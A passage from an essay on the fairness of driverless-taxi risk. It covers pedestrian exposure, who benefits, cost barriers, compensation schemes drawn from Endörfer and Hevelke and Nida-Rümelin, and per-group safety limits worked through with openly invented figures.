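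But the reply does not justify every robotaxi trip. It assumes that the machine replaces a human driver, but a trip that nobody would otherwise have made adds to the pedestrian's risk. It also assumes that her own risk falls, but in the invented example deaths among people on foot rise from 300 a year to 350. Their not having consented to the existing risk is not a good reason to increase it.

Human driving also comes with rules that developed over a century. Drivers need licences and usually insurance, police can stop them, and victims can sue them. Voters have had many chances to change these rules but far fewer to shape the rules for driverless fleets, and in some places a company started its service before lawmakers had written any. If someone wants to ban robotaxis only because people haven't consented to the risk, a fair reply is that people haven't consented to the risk from human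 drivers either. That is a poor reply to someone who wants compensation and a limit on the risk to pedestrians.

### Who gains

Blind people, people with epilepsy and older people who have given up driving could gain the most from driverless cars. They could see a doctor or a friend when they like without asking a relative for a lift, and research on driving cessation suggests that such trips matter a great deal. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin point out that a law requiring the user to watch the road and intervene would exclude many of these people. Such a law would also do little for safety if the user could not react in time.

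Many of these trips would be new and would add some risk for other people. But society already accepts that kind of risk when an 80-year-old drives to see a friend. It would be strange to refuse a blind woman the same trip because a machine was driving, particularly if the machine was less dangerous to pedestrians than the older driver.

How many people benefit depends on where the cars run, and so far they run mainly in large cities that already have taxis and buses. California's August decision allows Waymo to serve a much larger area but does not require it to, and Maxwell reports that the company will expand gradually and is concentrating first on San Diego.

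Cost also excludes people. If a ride costs $25, an older woman who makes two return trips a week would spend $5,200 a year. If she has just sold her car, she may save about that much on insurance, fuel and repairs. If she never had one and lives on a small pension, she can't afford the service. Some people also need more than a driver. A wheelchair user may need a ramp, and a frail person may need an arm to lean on between the front door and the car, which a driverless car can't offer as a taxi driver can.

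Whether the risk is fair therefore depends partly on access. Hansson's condition requires the system to benefit the people exposed to its risks. Someone who cannot drive and walks everywhere may be among the most exposed, but driverless taxis could also help her more than most people. If she can afford them and they serve her street, she may be better off overall even if walking becomes no safer. Otherwise, she bears the risk for other people's convenience. A city or state could subsidise fares for people who cannot drive, or require companies to serve poorer districts and run some accessible vehicles. These requirements would raise costs and might delay expansion, so they make most sense where a company already runs a profitable service nearby.

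### Compensation, published data and limits

Compensation is the obvious remedy for someone who bears a risk without sharing the benefit, but the timing of the payment matters. Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from an airliner. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be injured. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. The airlines could pay that to each of the ten victims, or pay all ten million people 50 cents in advance and give the victims nothing more. Both schemes cost $5 million.

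A person who cared only about average payments would have no reason to prefer either scheme beforehand. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb that he had already received his 50 cents. Endörfer therefore objects that the ex ante view cannot explain why Jeb should get the larger sum. Real people dislike large losses, and most would choose the insurance, but Endörfer replies that a slightly larger advance payment could persuade them to take that instead. Whatever this proves about contractualism, it is a good reason to pay the people whom robotaxis injure, rather than treat lower fares or safer streets for everyone as enough compensation.

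Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin prefer to spread the cost of crashes over all users of driverless cars, through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage. They reject blaming a user who had no real chance to prevent the crash, which they consider a form of defamation by the state. They also reject making the user whose car crashed pay for the whole accident, because everyone else who used such a car took the same risk. Manufacturers would stay liable for defects they knew about and chose not to fix, but not so heavily that they stopped developing the cars.

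They were writing when most people expected to own their driverless cars. A robotaxi company owns the car, controls the software and collects the fare, so it can pay for the insurance and pass the cost on to its passengers. This could be affordable. Waymo's figures imply about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If the average payment per crash were $100,000 (an invented figure), and the company paid even when another driver was at fault, the cost would be about 7 cents a mile. Victims would not have to prove that the software was negligent, which few could afford.

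No payment makes up for a death, so compensation cannot replace prevention. Endörfer also argues that some conduct is wrong even if the victim is fully compensated, such as firing a gun at someone's legs for fun. A company that knew its cars failed to detect people in yellow clothing and budgeted for the claims would be acting in much the same way.

Regulators can catch such problems only if they have data for each group. Companies could publish injuries and deaths by type of road user, age, disability and district, with the mileage in each district. For small groups, several companies would need to pool their figures, because chance has a large effect on small numbers. A district that averages three injuries a year will have six or more about one year in twelve by chance alone. Using several years of data, or counting near misses as well as injuries, would make the figures more reliable.

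Governments could then set a limit for each large group instead of one average for everybody. Such limits could be among the safety constraints that Koopman and Widen propose. In the invented region, the regulator might allow no more than 300 deaths outside vehicles, the same number as under human driving. Suppose the company meets the limit by making its cars drive more slowly near pedestrians, which reduces deaths outside vehicles to 290. The slower cars cause more rear-end collisions, so 520 people die in vehicles instead of 450.

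The total is then 810 deaths, ten more than without the limit but 190 fewer than with human drivers. Neither group is worse off than before. Someone who only adds up harms would object to the ten additional deaths. The regulator could answer that people in vehicles still get most of the benefit and chose to travel that way, while the people on foot had no say. That answer would be much weaker if the limit led to 150 additional deaths, so a regulator should estimate how many deaths each limit would add before imposing it.
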